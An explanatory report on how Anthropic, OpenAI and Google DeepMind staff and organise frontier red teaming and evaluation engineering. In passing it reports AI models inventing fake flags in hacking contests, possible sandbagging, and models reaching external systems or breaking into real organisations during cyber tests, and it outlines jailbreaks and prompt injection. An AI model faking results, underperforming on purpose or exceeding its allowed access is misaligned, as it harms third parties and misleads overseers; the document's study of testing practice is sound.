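# In-house frontier red teams and evaluation engineering at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

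## What in-house testing teams do and how their effort can be counted

AI developers employ staff to find out what a new model can do, how people could misuse it and whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, all do this before release and often during training too. Much of the work is called *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to find weaknesses before someone else does. Staff also run *evaluations*, which are repeatable tests that measure a capability or behaviour using a fixed task and a scoring rule. *Evaluation engineering* is the work of building and maintaining the software for these tests (the tasks, the test environments, the scoring and the pipelines that collect results).

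It is hard to establish how testing teams divide their effort between building automated tests and probing models by hand. The companies publish little about it, and even with perfect records, the answer would depend on what the company counted.

### Why developers test their own models

Each of the three companies works under a published *safety framework*, a policy that sets *capability thresholds*. These describe the dangerous abilities a model would need to have before the developer applies stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A model that passes this threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that passes the "Critical" threshold needs them while still in development. Anthropic's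 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable threshold for models that help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and has lower "Tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

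None of these thresholds is a number, so the testing teams exist largely to turn phrases such as "meaningful help to a novice" into tasks a model can pass or fail, run those tasks, and then say whether the model has crossed the threshold. The teams do not make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Google is less specific, requiring "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release.

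A threshold call in the summer of 2026 shows how directly the tests feed into decisions. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from internal evaluations of the past few days together with expert assessments. More evaluations followed, and on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. An outside evaluator who needs weeks to arrange access could hardly have kept that pace. (The framework itself may change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version that August, after an unreleased model had reached external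 systems during internal cyber testing.)

Speed is one argument for testing in-house. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two more. Internal staff know the early results and the details of a model's development, so they usually make the first choice of what to test, and they can work where intellectual property or legal concerns would keep outsiders away. The white paper also gives a reason not to rely on internal staff alone, which is that independent testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. A company that tests its own product and then decides on its release has an obvious conflict. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's rewritten policy, the outside research group GovAI welcomed the new Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.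 Most of what outsiders know about these companies' testing also rests largely on self-reporting, including what appears in a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results.

### Frontier red teams, security red teams and safeguards teams

The term "red team" causes confusion because it has an older meaning in computer security, where a red team simulates attacks on its own organisation to find holes in its defences. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports how Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, explained the difference. He said that a security red team protects the company from outsiders, while his team tries to protect society from the company's own products. His team studies how a model could help someone cause harm, and what next year's model will be able to do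 that this year's cannot.

The companies' own documents separate security testing from testing of the model. Google relies on penetration testing, in which hired or in-house attackers try to break in, to check the infrastructure that guards its models. It relies on automated evaluations and red teaming of the model to check the protections users encounter. Anthropic's page logging changes to its policy (2026) likewise lists simulated insider attacks and tampering with the software supply chain under security, separately from the section on misuse of the model.

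A safeguards team's third job is to build protections and test whether they work. A typical protection is a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. The team tests it by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the classifier fails to block it. Outsiders do some of this searching through *bug bounties*, programmes in which developers pay people for weaknesses they find and report. Anthropic aims to make its internal red-teaming better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programme combined, which suggests that it does not assume its own staff are the better attackers.

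This distinction affects how the work is counted, because two people might put much the same question to much the same model while one measures capability and the other tests a safeguard. Someone measuring what a model knows about pathogens wants the safeguards off, since a refusal would hide the knowledge, while someone testing the safeguards wants them on. Some work fits more than one category. *Prompt injection*, for example, is an instruction hidden in material an AI agent reads (a web page, an email) and meant to make the agent act against its user. It is a security problem, a flaw in the model's behaviour and a failed safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company set teams of its strongest models to work continuously on breaking out of its own closed training systems and reaching the live internet. Its target makes this a security exercise, but it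 is also *automated red-teaming*, in which software, usually another AI model, generates, tries and refines attacks. Whatever those models achieve is also evidence of how capable they are.

### One test from threat model to release decision

Three kinds of labour go into a test. *Tool building* means writing the software that runs it. *Hands-on probing* means a person interacting with a model and choosing each step based on what the model does. *Judgement* means deciding which risks to worry about, what a result means and what to do about it. A team would need all three to test, for example, whether a new model could break into a well-defended computer network on its own.

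Testing begins with a threat model, which sets out who attacks, with what resources, and what damage follows. This step relies on judgement, and a poor choice undermines every later step. In Anthropic's first large biology project, described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), specialists started by settling what information is dangerous, how pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how accurate and how frequent a model's answers would have to be. One alarming reply usually proves little, because a real attack requires many correct steps. For the network test, part of the threat model comes from OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, which describes a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

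The next step is designing the tasks. Hands-on probing helps here, because nobody can write a good test for behaviour that nobody has seen. Anthropic estimated that experts need 100 hours or more with a model to understand its true abilities in one field, and its biology project took over 150 hours with top biosecurity specialists across six months. The specialists learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it, and the project produced quantitative evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process at OpenAI, in which people write a first set of attacks by hand and software then multiplies them. They also report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found the model would sometimes unintentionally answer in an imitation of the user's own voice, which a prepared benchmark would probably have missed. Our imaginary team would have its hackers experiment with the model for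 some weeks, then settle on a chain of simulated machines with planted flaws and a secret code, a "flag", on the last one.

Then engineers build the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that keeps the model away from real systems, and the *grader*, the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. This work is almost all tool building, but it is less routine than it looks. According to Goldman, Keane Lucas of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team told a hacker convention that Claude, the company's model, had sometimes invented fake flags in hacking contests. A grader that checked only whether a submission looked like a flag would have scored those as break-ins. When the answer is an essay on laboratory technique instead of a code, the grader has to be an expert or another model following an expert's marking scheme, so the "automated" part still involves a fair amount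 of human judgement.

*Elicitation* means getting the model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training. It combines tool building with hands-on probing, since an engineer typically watches the model fail, guesses why, and changes the setup. OpenAI aims to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in stages). If the company plans to release the model's weights, testers should also try further training, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats a result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

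The bound can be loose. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing first or taking the best of several tries. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A model may also *sandbag*, performing worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's answer is to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound.

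Running the test takes mostly machine time. Someone has to keep the pipeline running and, ideally, watch what the model is doing, but each attempt takes almost no human effort, which is why the tools were built. Before deployment, OpenAI runs every model its framework covers through the full suite of what it calls Scalable Evaluations. Google may run lighter tests, including automated benchmarks, on later versions of a model to confirm that it is still below a threshold.

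People have to interpret the scores. If the model never reached the last machine, it may have been unable to, or the sandbox may have crashed on step three. To find out, someone reads the transcripts and perhaps tests the model again by hand. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. If the results remain unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive" (expert red-teaming, laboratory studies, outside assessments). An automated suite can therefore create manual work as well as save it, and it creates the most when a model is close to a threshold. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out now required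 assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

The last step is reporting, which again takes judgement, along with a good deal of writing. At OpenAI, the results and any caveats go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. A separate Safeguards Report describes which safeguards cover each route to severe harm and how well they work. The Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or propose tighter conditions, and leadership makes the decision.

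### Four ways to count one team

The question "how much of this is automated?" has several correct answers, as an invented example shows. In a team of 20, twelve people build tools, five probe models by hand, and three interpret and report the results. Over a year, the team's software makes 1,000,000 attempts to get something dangerous out of a model, and its people make 4,000. The software produces 40 serious findings and the people 20. The compute figures in the last row assume that a short attempt uses one unit, whether software or a person makes it, and that 10,000 of the software's attempts are long runs in which an agent works through a task, using 1,000 units each.

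| What one counts | Tool building or software | Probing by hand | Tool or software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people | 5 people (plus 3 who interpret and report) | 60% |
| Attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 99.6% |
| Serious findings | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Compute | 10,990,000 units | 4,000 units | 99.96% |

A writer could honestly describe this team as almost fully automated or stress that eight of its 20 people do not build tools.

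Attempts are the easiest thing to count but probably the least informative, because software can reword one failed attack ten thousand times and each rewording adds to the total. In the example, software needs 25,000 attempts for each serious finding and a person needs 200, so a human attempt is 125 times as productive. This overstates the case for hiring more hands-on testers, since each of them produces four findings a year and each tool builder produces 3.3. The builders' tools will also run again on the next model, whereas hands-on testers have to start over.

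Counting findings requires deciding who gets credit for them. Suppose 15 of the software's 40 findings began with a trick that a person discovered by hand and the software then varied, as in the loop Ahmad and colleagues describe. Crediting those 15 to the person raises the human share from a third to 35 out of 60, or 58%, with no change in what anyone did. Findings also differ in importance. One that shows a model is over a threshold can delay a release, while thirty small jailbreaks may go into a queue for patching.

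A smaller problem with staff numbers is that people also do work outside their job titles. If each of the 12 builders spends one day a week reading transcripts, tool building takes up 48% of the team's working time, even though builders make up 60% of the team.

Counting compute weights each attempt by the machine work it takes, which partly corrects the problem of treating a one-line prompt and a day-long agent run as equal. In the example, the long runs are 1% of the software's attempts and use 91% of the team's compute. Compute is a very poor measure of labour, though, because the five people who find a third of the serious problems use less than 0.05% of it. It does track expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure is for monitoring models at work, not testing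 them, but it shows that a company can publish this kind of number.

### What the companies publish

None of the three companies is known to publish staff time by activity. Their frameworks set out who makes decisions and what kinds of evidence count, but don't give staff hours. Such figures presumably exist in some form, since Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer accountable for giving the policy sufficient resources, and the officer would probably need to know who works on what.

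The closest thing to a published record of hours worked is Anthropic's figure of more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. It covers only one project in 2023 and leaves out the time engineers spent building the secure interface and the evaluations. Press figures are less precise. Goldman put Anthropic's Frontier Red Team at about 15 researchers in September 2025 and reported that it ran "thousands" of safety tests. The number of tests is a poor measure of effort, because a test might be a single question or a simulated intrusion that took a month to build.

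That leaves proxies, most of which relate to different rows of the table. Job advertisements are the closest match for the staff row, although they show the skills a company wants to add, not how its current employees spend their time. System cards show which tests software runs and which need people. They sometimes give the number of attempts, but almost never the labour involved. Direct contests between human and automated attackers provide evidence about findings, under conditions the organisers chose. Investigations of incidents don't match any row, but they can show whether anybody was watching while the automated tests ran, which the other sources leave out.

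## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: size, place and mandate

Anthropic expects its Frontier Red Team to publicise its findings, so a good deal about the team is public. The team's posts, press interviews and a CV its leader gave to Congress are enough to work out its rough size, its place in the company and how its work has changed since 2022.

### The biosecurity project and the first hires

Logan Graham has led the team since November 2022, according to the CV that Graham submitted for a House hearing in December 2025. The team's best-documented early work is its 2023 biology project, which involved 150 hours with specialists over six months. That is much more labour than running a script, but only about six hours a week, or roughly one month of one person's full-time work. The expertise required was a greater demand than the number of hours, because Anthropic wanted people with decades of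 experience in the field. It gave them a secure interface to the model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version.

The specialists found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, infrequently in most of the areas they studied but more often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to improve them further. It concluded that a model without protections could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone. It thought this effect was probably small but growing fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot verify the finding.

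Anthropic finished the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start. It especially wanted to measure how much faster a person could get towards causing harm with a model than with, for example, a search engine, and to repeat the measurement on each new generation of models. Specialists of that rank can't spend six months on every model, so as early as 2023 Anthropic planned to turn what they knew into automated evaluations and to build the tools to run them. It advertised for technical researchers who could quickly build prototypes on its own systems.

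### A small team in a fast-growing company

In December 2024, Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reported that the team had 11 people, a count the newsletter Ben's Bites repeated. By September 2025 it had about 15, and Graham's CV gives the same number three months later.

The company grew much faster. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to its stock-market filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so the team made up about 1.2% of the staff. For the team's count of 15, the nearest company figure is "roughly 2,000" employees, from Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* (February 2026), which gives a share of about 0.75%. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had 5,300 employees. The team would have needed about 62 people to keep its 2024 share, but no count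 of it from that period is known.

The team's share of staff can fall without Anthropic testing less. If software runs most of the tests, the team has no reason to grow as fast as the sales force. The headcount also excludes contractors. In his CV, Graham mentions "dozens of external contractors" alongside the 15 researchers, so contractors may well have outnumbered staff. He doesn't say what they did or for how long, and some may have worked for only a few days. Dividing the team's output by 15 would still overstate what each person produced.

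The researchers have varied backgrounds. Graham studied economics, took a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and advised the British prime minister on science and technology for two years. Keane Lucas, who presented the team's hacking results in 2025, is a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Goldman also found a bioengineering expert and three physicists on the team. Graham told her that he wanted "craftiness" more than expertise in any particular field. He also thought that the people who chose to join were, on average, more convinced than most that AI models would keep improving. That conviction probably helps them design tests for abilities that models don't have yet, but it could also affect how they interpret ambiguous scores.

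### The delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial. The results indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five went back to their hotel and spent hours going through the data, but they still didn't know whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days. TIME magazine reported the episode, and the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya retold it.

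If the team was still about the size the Wall Street Journal had reported two months earlier, nearly half of it was in that hotel room. The trial had already produced its results, but the people there still had to judge whether the results could be taken at face value, which no pipeline could do for them. Ten days is a long time for a company racing its competitors to release a model.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It evidently did so without its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because the first model released under them was a later one, Claude Opus 4. These protections tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and block answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic designed them for models that would significantly help a person obtain or use such weapons. It applied them to Opus 4 as a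 "precautionary and provisional" step, based on the red team's assessments. Anthropic had responded to doubt about Claude 3.7 Sonnet by spending more time on the question, but it added protections to Opus 4 without waiting for a firm answer.

Anthropic made the Opus 4 decision about two years after the biology project, at the early end of the forecast it had made at the time of that project. This is some evidence that the forecast was accurate, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had come true.

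### From the policy division to the Anthropic Institute

Until 2026 the team belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder who had led policy work at OpenAI. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to the technical leadership. According to Goldman, the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to security and research.

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). Clark became its leader, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Institute combined the Frontier Red Team with Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic also announced that Sarah Heck would lead Public Policy, which would work on issues where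 the company has its own position, such as export controls and infrastructure investment.

The red team therefore kept the same boss but was no longer in the same division as the staff who argue the company's case to governments. In June, Anthropic still filed one of the team's studies under "Policy".

Field reported in The Verge, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that the Institute started with about 30 people. That figure covers all three teams and several new hires, so it is only an upper limit on the red team's size in March 2026. Clark expected the Institute to double every year, which would bring it to about 60 people in March 2027. The red team alone would have needed roughly that many six months earlier to keep its 2024 share of the company's headcount.

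Clark also told Field that Anthropic has set aside no fixed share of its computing power for the Institute. The company reserves some for the main training of new models and divides the rest each week according to what seems most important. Clark didn't expect conflicts. But a team that tests mainly with software needs computing time as much as it needs staff, and under this arrangement it has to compete for that time each week in a company that is short of it.

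### What the safeguards and alignment teams test

The Frontier Red Team is one of the groups at Anthropic that test Claude. The safeguards team tests whether Claude recognises and refuses harmful requests, and its remit covers requests that involve a user's mental health or self-harm. Searching for jailbreaks is also safeguards work.

According to the red team's current web page, *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic's alignment team studies risks that come from the model itself and how to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless". Tests of whether a model deceives its users would therefore fall to the alignment team. In 2023, Anthropic thought the red team's methods might extend to deception as well.

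People work across these divisions. Graham's CV lists him as a co-author of a paper on safeguard classifiers, whose title mentions thousands of hours of red teaming, and of another on models trained to deceive. Anthropic also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, first to test whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information (it did not) and then to build a tool that flags dangerous nuclear conversations. The red team published on this work, although the tool would ordinarily be called a safeguard. The team's headcount is therefore best treated as a minimum for the number of people who test Claude.

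### From testing Claude to building defences

Publishing is part of the team's job. Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team explicitly tasked with finding such risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". In August 2025 the team started a blog, *Red*, for policymakers, civil society and other researchers, modelled on the informal updates of Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams.

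An early version of the blog lists six posts from June to November 2025, and five of them describe tests of what a model could do. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. It also measured how much Claude helped staff working with a robot dog. It entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for people, where Claude often finished in the top quarter but behind the best human teams. It tested the Claude 4 models on cyberattack tasks with an outside firm, Pattern Labs. It also showed that language models without special training in security could attack networks of dozens of machines once they had the right toolkit. The sixth post explained why Anthropic tests for biological risk.

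The work the team featured in the second half of 2026 looks quite different. One post announces OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software whose maintainers sign up for it. It grew out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and outside organisations use Claude to find flaws in software. A second post describes how the team used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries within a few weeks. A third reports progress on cryptographic proofs for language models, and a fourth describes how Claude traced the origins of a widely used cryptographic standard. Only the fifth assesses a model's ability to attack, and that model, GLM-5.3, is from another developer. The team found it strong at building complete cyber exploits on its own, and criticised its release without meaningful safeguards.

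None of the five describes a test of a new Claude model against a capability threshold. The page gives the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and "prototyping defenses against them". A 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, includes tools for finding and patching vulnerabilities among its sample projects. The description of the team's work no longer names biosecurity, one of the three subjects *Red* named in 2025, and now refers more broadly to national security.

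The team has also begun to study attackers directly. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises its analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. The researchers matched each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Two thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, while 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share that the team rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The sample included only cases with enough detail to analyse, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own scoring system, so the rise is suggestive at best. Such work can still improve a threat model. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different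 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. A test designer would do better to look at which stage of an attack the AI is helping with.

Results from testing Claude before release go into system cards, and routine automated tests repeated for each model are rarely interesting enough for a blog post, so the posts aren't evidence that the team has stopped this testing. They do show that most of the team's new effort involves building tools. They also complicate the split between building and probing, since a scanner that finds flaws in other people's software isn't a test of Claude, even though the same engineers could build both.

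### Safety findings as promotion

Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and researches red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said that by putting its team under policy, Anthropic treated catastrophic risk as a political, reputational and regulatory matter as well as a technical one. She thought this probably gave the company leverage in Washington, and that it showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy".

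Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He said the team produces evidence for the company's own decisions and for public debate, and he hoped publishing it would encourage others to work on the same risks. He expected this to create a far larger market for AI, but said safety was the primary motive. Six months later, he told Field more bluntly that Anthropic's spending on safety was "not a cost center but a profit center", because businesses buy from companies they trust. Graham said the public needs to know about these risks, and that the team had worked out which information was too sensitive to share.

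Clark concedes most of Weedon's point in his replies. He doesn't deny that the findings help sell Claude, and holds that the two purposes align. They often do, but they can conflict when a finding is true and bad for business, or when the team has to choose what to study next. The GLM-5.3 post is useful to anyone who defends a network, and it also makes a competitor look reckless. In *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Revell (2026) reported that Graham called for industry-wide safety standards in July 2026. Graham was speaking both as the head of a testing team and for a company that would have to compete under those standards.

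Field asked Clark what would happen when the research made Anthropic look bad. Clark replied that the founders shared a belief in disclosure and that he had recently discussed it with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Some evidence supports him. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* under the red team's label, an embarrassing admission that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The post is weaker evidence of a habit of candour because Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar breach of its own.

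Clark also described a limit to the duty to publish. He told Goldman that Anthropic's forecast of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came from the team's tests, and that he trusted the scores because nobody had ever published the tests, so no model could have seen the answers. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check the evidence behind one of the company's most consequential public claims.

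Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, was more concerned with whether anyone has to listen to the team than with its place in the company. His test was whether Anthropic would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. He said nobody could yet know, because it would depend on who was in charge at the time, and he wondered whether the same leaders would still be there in two years. Amodei, Clark and Graham were all still there a year later.

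The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a small example of the kind Lin meant. Commercial pressure against such delays has since grown, because Anthropic now has shareholders who want profits. It listed its shares in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Amodei promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe.

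## OpenAI's preparedness work: one team or several

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has had the same leader throughout, while OpenAI's nearest equivalent, Preparedness, has had three heads since 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether Preparedness still existed. No headcount for the team has been found for any year, and counting its staff would require knowing who belongs to it.

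### Three heads in three years

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would "tightly connect" capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming. It would cover cybersecurity, persuasion tailored to individuals, models that copy themselves and adapt on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The technology site DIGIT reported two vacancies at launch, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. Presumably the researcher would work out what to test for and the engineer would build the tests. In December OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which gave the team a formal basis and created the Safety Advisory Group as a separate body.

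In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning, without announcing it. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard four years earlier, managed the daily work. Candela left the role after about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern three weeks earlier on a team that applies AI to healthcare.

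An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some handling capabilities, some evaluations and some safety mitigations. The company had also put all governance of the work under the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was serving a one-year term. OpenAI was already describing the work as distributed 16 months before the Financial Times reported that the team was gone.

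OpenAI seems to have had no Head of Preparedness for the rest of 2025. That December, it advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus equity, and chief executive Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). On 4 February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job. Scandinaro came from Anthropic's technical staff, where he had spent nine months, and before that he had been a product manager at Google DeepMind. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* quotes Altman as looking forward to working with him on changes "across our entire company". That sounds more like coordinating work across teams than running a large testing unit, although Altman didn't say how many people Scandinaro would manage.

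### Safety moves under research

On 10 July 2026 Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His responsibilities had included the preparedness evaluations. Chief research officer Mark Chen wrote in a memo to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

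Scandinaro was still Head of Preparedness at that point, as Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted. It is unclear whether he reported to Jain or directly to Glaese. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Her year as chair of the Safety Advisory Group should have ended some months earlier, so the group may not have lost its chair. Outsiders can't easily check, because the 2025 framework doesn't name the group's members.

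### The August dispute

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relays that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber. Scandinaro had stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock-market listing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* called the change a staff cut, but according to The Next Web nobody appeared to have lost a job.

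OpenAI disputed the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the statement to its article on 18 August, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

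In both accounts, senior people are each responsible for one subject, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Neither gives the number of staff or says whether the specialists share a budget, a work plan or a manager below Jain.

Both accounts could be accurate if they mean different things by "team". OpenAI may count everyone in the company who does preparedness work, while the Financial Times may mean a unit with its own head. OpenAI's denial fits the looser meaning better. If Preparedness still had a head, naming that person would have been the simplest rebuttal, but the spokesperson named Jain, whose job covers safety in general. Scandinaro's new work matches the self-improvement post in OpenAI's list, which suggests that the former head of the whole programme now runs a third of it, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

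The Next Web also argued that decisions about dangerous capabilities now rest with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". That goes further than either the Financial Times or OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times referred only to existing teams. OpenAI says the subject leaders all report to the head of safety, so they may never have left the safety organisation.

### Departures, a return and outside assessors

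OpenAI hasn't settled the question since. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported that month could specify who owns the work, but in the meantime OpenAI kept using the existing version. Its decision on 1 September to rate Astra Critical for cyber shows that the process continued after whatever happened in July, but not that the team did. In November, OpenAI described how it reviews models during research, during internal use and after release. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that a board committee oversees them, but it included no role for a Preparedness team.

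Madry had left OpenAI altogether in May 2026. On 19 October he announced that he was coming back and that his absence had turned out to be more of a sabbatical. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had asked Madry to work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress and on how these should shape OpenAI's strategy, which is a different job from running tests. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) points out that neither man mentioned a formal title. There is no public sign that Madry, the founding head of Preparedness, will lead it again.

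Other people who knew about the testing left that month. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said it fired them because they had broken its rules on sensitive information, not because of their safety concerns. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its own investigation into the researchers, so outsiders can't tell who is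 right. Either way, the firings could make remaining staff more cautious about talking to outside evaluators.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, or 24 person-months if all work full-time. OpenAI has not given as firm a staffing figure for any of its own testing teams. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models.

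These assessors supplement OpenAI's preparedness staff but don't replace them, because their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not whether a model has crossed a threshold for biology or cyber. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but objected that their access fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. For instance, they can't read the company's Slack. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the sort of question the dispute over Preparedness raises.

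### A central team or specialists beside the builders

A single team can see how findings in different subjects fit together. Suppose a model breaks out of its sandbox and uses stolen credentials to reach another system. The cyber lead would see hacking skill, the self-improvement lead would see an agent acting on its own, and the alignment staff would see a model ignoring its limits. Each might reasonably judge the event tolerable from their own perspective, so someone has to consider all three judgements together. According to OpenAI, that person is now Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

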